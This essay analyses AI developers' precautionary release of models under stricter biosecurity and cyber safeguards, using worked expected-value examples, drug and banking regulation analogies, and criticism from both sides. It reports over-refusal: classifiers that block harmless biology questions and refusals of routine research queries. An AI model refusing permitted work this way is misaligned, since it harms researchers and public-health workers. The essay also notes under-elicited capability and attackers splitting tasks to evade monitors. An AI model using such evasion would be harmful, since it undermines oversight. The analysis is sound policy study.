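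Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations, as Nolan reported. He reasoned that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, which require materials that are very hard to get. The world's safety from biological weapons therefore depends more on how few people have the necessary knowledge and laboratory skills. Barak thought that ChatGPT agent, without mitigations, could narrow the gap in knowledge and give advice closer to an expert's. Keren Gu likewise defended activating the safeguards without definitive evidence.

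Support also came from outside the industry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary by Teran, one of its technical consultants. She recommended that other developers follow OpenAI in classing a model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", and called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. But she thought the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect a malicious user and step in.

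Barak, Gu and Teran were all comparing strict safeguards with weaker ones. Their remarks are a good argument against releasing ChatGPT agent with ordinary protections, but they don't show that it should have been released at all, which takes a longer argument.

### The argument in three premises

The first premise is that wrongly keeping the old safeguards could do far more harm than wrongly tightening them. If a developer applies the stricter level to a model that doesn't need it, the safeguards block some legitimate questions and the developer pays for extra computing. If the developer keeps the old level for a model that has crossed the capability threshold, an amateur may get the help needed to kill thousands of people. An unnecessary safeguard can also be lifted later, unlike an attack, which is irreversible. A developer should therefore accept applying the stricter level unnecessarily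 many times to avoid missing one dangerous model.

Anthropic designed its safeguards to limit the downsides of activating them needlessly. Its classifiers target extended help with making a biological weapon and are not intended to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic can also exempt organisations whose legitimacy and security it has checked. It accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests, but expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. In its tests before launch, computing costs rose moderately.

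One error being worse than the other is a reason for caution, but withholding the model would be more cautious than releasing it with extra safeguards. The defence therefore also depends on the premise that evaluation takes longer as models approach a threshold, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. Waiting for a conclusive result would delay the models nearest the threshold the longest, with no guarantee of an answer. Meanwhile, users would go without a model that might be harmless.

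The third premise is that the developer can put safeguards in place before it knows whether the model has crossed the threshold. To build a classifier, the developer only needs to know what kind of help would be dangerous if the model had crossed it. This premise is more plausible for biological weapons than for some other dangers. Anthropic's expert advisers told it that most of the risk comes from help with long processes that involve repeated use of the model. Teran reports that OpenAI likewise found that a would-be attacker would need weeks or months of sustained interaction. Monitoring therefore has many more chances to catch an attacker than it would if a single answer were enough.

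Together, the three premises favour releasing the model under the stricter safeguard level over both alternatives. A critic can accept all three and still reject the conclusion, because it also depends on how large the downsides are and how well the safeguards work.

### A worked comparison

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of having crossed the threshold, and releasing it brings a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units. The stricter safeguards reduce the net benefit by 1, and waiting until the evaluation is conclusive reduces it by 2. Releasing a model that is above the threshold without the stricter safeguards causes an expected harm of 200, and the safeguards remove a share *r* of that harm.

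With *r* at 0.95, the safeguards leave a harm of 10 if the model is above the threshold. The three options then compare as follows:

| Choice | Value if the model is below (chance 0.8) | Value if the model is above (chance 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release under the old level | 10 | −190 | −30 |
| Release under the stricter level | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Wait, then release only if the model is below | 8 | −2 | 6 |

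The stricter level does far better than the old one, and would still do better if the danger were much less likely. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, release under the old level is worth 10 − 200*p* and release under the stricter level is worth 9 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/190, or about half of one per cent, and the stricter level is better whenever *p* is higher. In this example, a developer that waited for proof before activating the stricter safeguards would make a serious mistake.

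The comparison with waiting is much closer. Release under the stricter level is worth 9 − 40(1 − *r*), while waiting is worth 6. The two are equal at *r* = 0.925, so the developer should release the model if the safeguards remove 95% of the harm but wait if they remove 90%. Whether precautionary activation is better than waiting can therefore depend on a few percentage points of effectiveness, which a developer would find very hard to measure.

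The chance that the model has crossed the threshold can matter too. Let *B* be the benefit of release, *c* the cost of the safeguards, *w* the cost of waiting and *H* the harm without safeguards. Release under the stricter level is better than waiting when

(*w* − *c*) + *p* × [*B* − *H*(1 − *r*)] > 0.

At *r* = 0.95, the remaining harm of 10 equals the benefit of 10, so the bracket is zero and *p* does not affect the choice. Release is better because the loss from waiting is larger than the loss from the safeguards. At *r* = 0.9, the bracket is −10, and release is better only if *p* is below 0.1. The developer should then release the model if *p* is one in twenty and wait if it is nineteen in twenty. A finding of "cannot rule out" is consistent with both values, so it is not enough to decide.

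This complicates Anthropic's argument about learning from experience. New safeguards are likely to work less well in their first months than later, so the developer learns while *r* is low. That is worthwhile if the model is probably below the threshold, but if it is probably above, the public bears the risk of the faults the developer is learning from.

The −1 in the table is the value of releasing a model known to be above the threshold, with safeguards that remove 95% of the harm. Because this value is negative, the developer should withdraw such a model. Release is worth 7 on average only because the model has an 80% chance of being below the threshold, where release is worth 9. The approval is therefore right only while the evaluation continues and can end in withdrawal.

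The example also shows the value of finishing the evaluation. With an instant, free and perfect test, the developer could lift the safeguards from a model below the threshold, making it worth 10, and withdraw a model above it, making it worth 0. This would raise the expected value from 7 to 8, with 0.8 of the gain coming from removing unnecessary restrictions and 0.2 from withdrawing a dangerous model. A developer that stops testing gives up both gains, and it also avoids the one finding that would require it to withdraw the model.

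Withdrawal would be unnecessary if the safeguards were slightly better, because once *r* exceeds 0.955, releasing even a model known to be above the threshold has a positive value under the stricter level. The frameworks allow companies to release such models once the stricter measures are in place, which presupposes safeguards of this quality. Between 0.925 and 0.955, release is justified only if it is provisional. A developer that does not know whether its safeguards exceed 0.955 therefore has to be ready to withdraw the model.

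### How other fields approve before the evidence is complete

Medicines regulators have made decisions of this kind for decades. In the European Union, a company can obtain a conditional marketing authorisation for a drug before it has collected all the usual data. The European Medicines Agency considers this appropriate when the benefit of having the medicine immediately outweighs the limitations of the data, typically for a medicine that could meet an unmet medical need. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) requires the company to complete or start studies that can confirm that the benefits exceed the risks. The European Commission described these obligations as a way to give patients access without authorising medicines that do more harm than good.

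The United States has a similar route called accelerated approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for longer survival. The FDA generally makes the approval conditional on further trials to verify the benefit, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA issues draft guidance describing when a confirmatory trial of a drug* (2025). A surrogate endpoint resembles a proxy evaluation, since both replace an outcome that nobody can measure in time.

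Accelerated drug approval differs from the release of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in two ways, both of which suggest that an AI developer needs stricter conditions than a drug company does. The main open question about a drug is usually whether it helps patients, whereas few people doubted that the AI products were useful, and the open question was whether they created a small chance of a catastrophe. A drug's side effects also fall on patients who have a disease to treat and a doctor to advise them, while the victims of a biological attack would have had no say in the release.

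European law also distinguishes conditional authorisation from authorisation in exceptional circumstances. Regulators grant a conditional authorisation before all the data are available because they expect the rest to come, and convert it into an ordinary one when it does. An authorisation in exceptional circumstances can keep its special status indefinitely. Developers who compare their releases to conditional approval are therefore assuming that further evaluation can produce an answer.

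Banking offers a comparison in which no public regulator approves each product. Banks use statistical models to estimate things like loan losses, and they are supposed to validate a model before using it, which means checking that it works and finding where it fails. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that an urgent business need may sometimes require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then give more attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people involved, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, so it is only an analogy for Claude or ChatGPT.

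Banks sometimes face a problem similar to inconclusive AI evaluations when they lack the data to validate a model properly, however long they wait. For such cases, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) recommended telling senior management about the limitations in full and compensating for them, for instance by restricting the model's use or relying on other models as well.

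British supervisors expect a bank to decide how it will handle model exceptions before one comes up. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) asks the board to set limits on model use and on exceptions. The bank's policies should also name the people or committees that approve models and specify how staff escalate exceptions to validation. A 2022 draft from the Authority said that exceptions for model use "should be temporary" and have senior management's support. The Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) records that the final principle on escalation became less prescriptive.

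### Six conditions for a sound approval

The worked example and the practice of these regulators suggest six conditions that a precautionary release should meet to count as a sound conditional approval:

- A named doubt: the developer states which threshold it could not rule out and which results left the question open, so that others can tell what evidence would settle it.
- Controls fit for the worse case: the developer judges its safeguards on the assumption that the model is above the threshold, since that is when they matter.
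- Limits on use: while the doubt lasts, the developer restricts who can use the model's most dangerous abilities and for what purposes.
- A deadline for the missing work: the developer publishes what it still has to do and by when.
- An independent approver: someone who does not gain from the release has the power to refuse it.
- A rule for exit: the developer states in advance which finding would lead it to relax the safeguards and which would lead it to withdraw the model.

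The first three conditions concern the day of release, when the developer has a commercial incentive to meet them to get permission to launch. The others are harder to enforce because once the product is on sale, the developer already has the revenue, and further study can threaten it.

Medicines regulators try to hold companies to the conditions of their approval by setting deadlines. PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a summary of the EU rules, explains that the authorisation sets out the company's obligations and a timetable, both of which are public. The authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the company must apply at least six months before it expires and submit an interim report. A company that does nothing loses its permission to sell the drug, whereas an AI developer's model stays on the market by default.

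Even with a regulator watching, promised work often comes late. Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated approval* describes a company that had more than four years to complete its confirmatory study and still fell behind schedule several times. Pink Sheet had earlier put the timeline for the follow-up trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, at 3,189 days, or almost nine years. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is* that some companies had not enrolled any patients or even finalised a trial plan more than a year after approval.

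Congress responded to such delays in 2022 by letting the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval or within a set time afterwards. The FDA can also specify the study plan, enrolment targets and a target completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). The equivalent for an AI developer would be to have the next evaluation designed and running by launch day.

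Europe's record is better but still mixed. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) examined 69 obligations attached to 26 medicines that received conditional authorisation between 2006 and 2016. The wording or due date of 27 obligations (39%) changed after authorisation. The European Medicines Agency's own ten-year review, which OrphaNews (2017) summarised, found that about 70% of obligations needed no extension. That rate is respectable, but these companies depend on a regulator for renewal every year, and a company that can set and move its own deadlines without permission has less reason to meet them.

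The worked example also indicates why the approver should be independent. The developer earns much of the benefit of a release, while the harm falls mostly on strangers. Suppose the developer counted only a tenth of the harm. At *r* = 0.95, it would value a model known to be above the threshold at 9 − 1 = 8 and keep it on the market, although the model's value to society is −1. The developer could make this mistake without being dishonest, just by giving more weight to its own gains than to other people's losses.

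An independent approver does not have to be a government agency. Bank supervisors let a bank's own staff validate its models if those staff have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to force changes. The 2011 American guidance added that validators should generally have no stake in whether the model passes. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, the FDA proposed a comparable arrangement in draft guidance for disputes over withdrawing a drug. It would consult an advisory committee and let the heads of its other product centres decide, so the centre that wants to withdraw the drug would not make the final decision. Under the AI frameworks of 2025, by contrast, the chief executive makes the decision or takes part in it.

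The sixth condition, a rule for exit, has proved difficult for drug regulators too. OrphaNews reported that no conditionally authorised medicine had to be suspended or revoked in the first ten years of the European scheme. Regulators may have chosen well, or they may have been reluctant to remove drugs that patients were already taking. In the United States, Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, took so long to withdraw that FDA officials had it in mind when they planned a faster procedure, according to Endpoints News' *CDER leaders ready to implement swifter accelerated approval withdrawal process*.

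Conditional approval is sometimes withdrawn as intended. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated approval confirmatory trial status 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, lists the withdrawal of both approved uses of the cancer drug Tazverik in June 2026. The manufacturer had continued the confirmatory trial, which produced a safety warning, and the drug left the market.

An AI developer could in principle withdraw a product faster than a drug company, since it can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. But it cannot take back what users have already learned from the model, and it cannot switch off a stolen copy. A rule for withdrawing the model therefore protects the public only if the other safeguards, including the security of the weights, have held until the developer uses it.

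## The case that it ships models too early, and the case that it restricts users without proof

Two groups reject the comparison with conditional approval. Some AI safety researchers and journalists argue that the companies release models before finding out how dangerous the models are. Some biologists and other users argue that the companies block ordinary work without showing that their models are dangerous. Both groups complain that outsiders can't check the companies' evaluations.

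### Releasing a model without answering the question

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog ailabwatch, objects more to the missing reasoning in developers' reports than to the scores they publish. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that companies rarely explain what their results mean for safety or what result would change their minds. For example, Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. He also called Anthropic's cut-offs for the bioweapons-acquisition trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions "absurd". He has a point about the trial, since no model could have reached its upper cut-off.

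Stein-Perlman also thinks that developers underestimate their models through poor elicitation, meaning they fail to get the best performance a model can give. His review notes that Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the model before it. Anthropic cautions that the two scores are not directly comparable. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, but the company's own tests had not shown that.

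Weak elicitation is especially risky in precautionary releases, because Anthropic must also show that the model falls short of the next threshold up. If testing misses some of the model's ability, the company could be applying ASL-3 to a model that needs ASL-4.

These complaints point to a problem with incentives. Precautionary activation allows a company to release a model without determining whether it has crossed the safety framework's threshold, and after the release the company has little reason to keep investigating. If it finds that the model is below the threshold, it can drop some safeguards and save some money, but if the model is above, it has to keep its current safeguards and tell the public that its product can help amateurs make biological weapons. Leaving the question open is more comfortable, particularly when a newer model will soon replace this one.

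The company also writes the threshold, runs the tests and earns the revenue. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and ailabwatch objects that this wording would fit any level of danger. The High threshold for biology also doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI can therefore decide what counts as crossing the threshold and which safeguards are adequate. Stein-Perlman doesn't expect OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group or board to stop the leadership if it wants to go ahead.

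Defenders can reply that it matters less whether the model is above the threshold once the stricter safeguards are in place. If confirming that it is would require only the measures the company already applies, the public loses little while the question stays open. But this is true only if those measures are strong enough for a dangerous model and the company has really ruled out that the model reaches the higher threshold.

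### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete, that the policy in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 did not publicly define ASL-4.

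An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, which redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define the next level in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had also originally promised to define "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model, and that the current policy has none for ASL-4.

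Lovely also objected to how Anthropic made the change. The company's main version history did not flag it, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discusses it. A reader of Obsolete defended the company, noting that it had listed the change in its changelog and replaced the old promise with a commitment to revisit its thresholds on reaching a new level. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic can rewrite its commitments at any time, saying that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic also designed that process, and no outside body enforces it.

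Anthropic did not break the policy that applied in May 2025, and it had dropped the promise seven months earlier, before it was due. But the public lost a way to check the finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. The model's release depended on that finding, and one of the tests behind it had no clear pass mark. If Anthropic had published its warning signs before training the model, outsiders could have checked the finding against them.

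When Lovely posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Obsolete asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having determined that it was one. Anthropic did not use this defence in its answers to Lovely. Precautionary wording still has a weakness here, because if a duty begins when a model "reaches" a level, a company that only ever "treats" its models as having reached it can argue that the duty never begins.

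The wording can also earn a company credit for doing what it had to do. Obsolete, in a critical article, still gave Anthropic credit for applying substantial safeguards when it was uncertain whether they were needed. On the stricter reading of Anthropic's policy, that uncertainty made the safeguards compulsory.

In Anthropic's favour, it was open about its doubts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that "we can't rule it out". Another commenter on Obsolete's forum post thought the change to the promise was bad but found it far worse that other companies neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable measures against them.

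### Holding an undetermined model back

A stronger demand is that the company should keep a model off the market until it can show that the model is below the threshold. One argument for this is that the victims of an attack would have had no say in the release. Another is that, in the previous section's worked comparison, waiting became the better choice once the safeguards fell slightly short.

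Anthropic has since decided against making one model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In the model's 2026 system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the large increase in the model's capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This is a precedent for restricting a model because the company considers it very capable, but not for restricting one because the tests were inconclusive.

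Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that holding the model back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". That is a modest delay if the alternative is a real chance of catastrophe. But the estimate covers the time needed to improve the classifiers, and finding out exactly what a model can do for an amateur weapon-maker might take longer.

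Despite his criticisms, Stein-Perlman doesn't support a general rule of delay. Ailabwatch calls delaying deployment "costly and usually unnecessary" and recommends a safety buffer instead, where the developer adds an allowance to its test results for what better elicitation might achieve and judges the model on the higher figure. He also considers misuse through a company's own service relatively low-stakes, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything worse happened, and the company could then withdraw the model. That argument is less reassuring for biological weapons than for hacking, since the first successful misuse could cause an epidemic.

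A rule that delayed release after inconclusive results could also bias how those results are interpreted. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an inconclusive result means the company must add some safeguards, but under a delay rule it would postpone the launch. The executives who interpret the results would then have a much stronger reason to declare a borderline model safe. They have the discretion to do so, as when Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though the model had scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks. The demand to delay models therefore makes most sense when paired with a demand for independent evaluators.

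Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked instead of holding back the whole model, so people could use it for other work while the company improved its classifiers. That reduced the danger of releasing too early, but it also produced the strongest evidence for the complaint that Anthropic restricts users without proof.

### What the safeguards cost users

Biologists and students who tried to use Fable 5 found the stricter safeguards far more disruptive than the slight inconvenience that had been expected. By then, Anthropic no longer justified the safeguards by uncertainty alone, and said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Many of the users who complained in 2026 were therefore objecting to evidence they found unconvincing, rather than to restrictions based on admitted uncertainty.

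seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of academic test questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
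| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another about how long muscles take to recover after intense exercise. The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why the classifiers blocked more high-school biology than virology, but not the contrast with Opus 4.8. The test captures one configuration at one moment, as seconds0 warns, but its results fit Anthropic's account that nearly all biology was blocked at launch.

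Users complained publicly when Fable 5 returned in July after a government order had taken it offline. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several of their posts. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, shared a screenshot in which the model apparently refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and said he had had enough of "these nonsense safeguards". Another user got a basic answer about mitochondria, with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

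In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Anthropic reported that in its own testing the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

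Researchers continued to run into refusals. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a September test of several models on a question about removing human DNA from patient samples, a step that helps laboratories identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist who knows the method well scored two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The article also describes Claude's safeguards as erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

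One question and one grader can't show how often such refusals happen. Still, if free models answer the same questions, the safeguards burden honest researchers without keeping the information from anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI accept a version of this argument in the exceptions their frameworks make when rival models lack safeguards. But bede.im's comparison used a harmless question, so it doesn't show that the open models would be equally good at helping someone make a weapon.

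Restrictions that block legitimate researchers can also harm public health. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models.

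### The demand for evidence of danger

Some critics think the companies should have to demonstrate the danger before they restrict anyone. An anonymous biologist argued for this in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post that criticized the safeguards on Fable 5 and Anthropic's calls for government regulation. The biologist wrote that people can misuse every technology, so anyone who wants special restrictions on one must show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. According to the biologist, Anthropic had offered no empirical argument that current models make mass murder easier than other technologies do.

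The biologist gave two reasons to doubt the danger. Progress in biology depends on slow physical experiments, so more intelligence alone doesn't produce results. Models and science also improve gradually, so society has time to watch what happens and respond, without imposing restrictions in advance.

The post also questions whether Anthropic's tests can be trusted. Outsiders can't inspect the data or the grading behind its biosecurity evaluations, so the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis that Anthropic shares with people who apply for access. Within an hour, the biologist found several apparent errors. One question asked which human organ some data came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another asked which sample a particular bacterium had contaminated, but the sample given as the answer contained no sign of it. The biologist conceded that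 some of these criticisms might be mistaken. Errors in this benchmark are only indirect evidence about the confidential tests.

Requiring strict proof of danger is unreasonable when nobody can safely run the real test and a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary restriction. Gradual progress doesn't rule out danger either, because small improvements can still take a model past a threshold. The point about physical experiments is stronger, and trials with novices in a real laboratory can provide evidence on it.

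The biologist and Stein-Perlman largely agree about the secrecy of the tests. Stein-Perlman thinks models may be more dangerous than the companies admit, the biologist thinks they may be less so, and the published reports contain too little information to settle the disagreement. Fable 5's safeguards made independent checks even harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged questions never reached Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered them instead in Anthropic's own apps, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

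A more cynical explanation is that warnings of danger are advertising. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its stock-market flotation. The flotation could value the company at $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Some of the company's press statements were dramatic. According to Obsolete, Kaplan told TIME that a user could try to make something like COVID and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

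If the warnings were only advertising, they also hurt Anthropic's business. They came with restrictions that annoyed paying customers. NDTV Profit reported that in June Anthropic also had to disable Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls on national security grounds. The biologist writing for Cremieux thought that Anthropic had partly brought the controls on itself by comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons. A commercial motive could lead a company either to exaggerate the danger or to play it down, so outsiders can't judge from the motive alone whether a model is dangerous.

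### Trusted access as a remedy

Both companies have tried to reduce the burden on legitimate users through trusted-access schemes, which loosen restrictions for people or organisations that pass a check. OpenAI introduced one alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026 and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older, less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but admitted that the monitors would sometimes flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security.

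If the monitors restrict a user's account, the user can regain full access by verifying their identity, and businesses can apply for access for whole teams. OpenAI conceded that this may not suit everyone. It planned to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases, so that very few people would need to verify.

Access for biologists is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, those with both beneficial and harmful applications, but only for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI also considers their biosafety, security controls and intended use of the model. A student or an independent researcher has to work with the standard safeguards.

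Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of safeguards. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 as available only through trusted access, with safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. For the later Mythos 5.2, *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a Life Sciences Verification Program to which biologists can apply and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams.

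These schemes partly answer both criticisms. Vetted professionals get the abilities they need, and the public version can keep stricter limits while the company remains unsure of the danger. But an identity check doesn't establish what a user intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and a weapon-maker could ask many of the same questions, and that an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks.

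Trusted access also gives the developer power over other people's research. Business Standard reported that Anthropic has built a biology laboratory and announced plans for its own drug programmes, although a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. The company therefore decides which outside biologists may use abilities that it can use in its own research.

### Four questions of fact

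Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much inconvenience a small chance of catastrophe can justify. But defenders and both groups of critics also depend on the answers to four factual questions:

1. Could the evaluations have settled whether the model had crossed the threshold? If a few more weeks of testing would have been enough, the companies released their models too early and restricted users without evidence they could have had. If no feasible test would have worked, waiting for an answer or demanding proof achieves little.
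2. Would the safeguards be enough if the model had crossed the threshold? If they would, releasing the model is defensible whatever the true answer. If determined attackers can get past safeguards that stop honest biologists, both groups of critics have a strong case.
3. Do developers apply every safeguard that the stricter level requires? Defenders assume that they do, and a company that applies only some of them has not treated its model as dangerous, whatever it announces.
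4. Does the provisional status ever end? If companies finish the evaluation and act on the result, the comparison with conditional approval holds. If they don't, the public lives with an unexamined danger, and users live with restrictions that nobody has shown to be necessary.

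## Could the evaluations have settled the question?

More testing would have helped only if it fixed whatever made the results inconclusive. Some of the tests were too easy, some trials had too few participants, and many tests measured a skill that is only one part of the danger. A developer could correct some of these problems before launch, but others would take most of a year, and a few have nothing to do with testing.

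### How much a passed test tells a developer

Proxy evaluations can clear a model but cannot confirm that it is dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is above the threshold. A model above the threshold would certainly pass the test, and a model below it has a 50% chance of passing. If the model fails, the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold. If it passes, the chance that it is above rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, which still leaves the finding undetermined.

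The result changes with the quality of the test. These numbers are also invented, and each row starts from the same 20%:

| Kind of test | Chance the model is above, if it passes | Chance the model is above, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proxy: half of models below the threshold pass | 33% | 0% |
| Saturated proxy: 95% of models below the threshold pass | 21% | 0% |
| Weak elicitation: as the sound proxy, but a fifth of models above the threshold fail | 29% | 9% |
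| Rule-in test: only 5% of models below the threshold pass | 83% | 0% |

A saturated test is one that nearly every new model passes, so the developer learns little from a pass. Weak elicitation undermines a fail more than a pass, because the model may have the skill without showing it. A pass can come close to confirming the danger only if models below the threshold rarely pass the test, and such a test usually has to resemble the dangerous act itself.

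Passing several proxies is stronger evidence than passing one, but only if they are different enough. Passing three independent, sound proxies would raise the 20% to 67%. But a model that does well on one hacking test tends to do well on the others, so the true figure would be lower.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: three skills and three tests

OpenAI followed this logic openly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High capability in cybersecurity as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

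OpenAI studied past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either route, and found that every one had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced vulnerabilities, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI assigned a test to each skill and set a canary threshold, a score that signals possible but not proven danger:

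| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Limits that OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden code | Equal | Equal | Isolated skills and scripted paths, not whole campaigns |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less than those in operating systems |
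| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of attacks on emulated networks | 53% | 80% | No defenders who might interrupt the attack, and less clutter than a real network |

Because of these limits, OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. Earlier models had missed at least one of the canary thresholds, and OpenAI used this, along with other evidence, to conclude that they were below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out High capability and applied the stricter safeguards.

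The Cyber Range result is the clearest sign of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Since the older model scored one higher than its successor, a difference of one scenario means little, but a gain of four is harder to dismiss. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

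A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. This works well for ruling out High capability, since a model that succeeded 20% of the time would fail all 16 attempts only about 3% of the time. It is less useful for confirming High capability, which also requires consistency, because a model that succeeded only 5% of the time would still pass more often than not.

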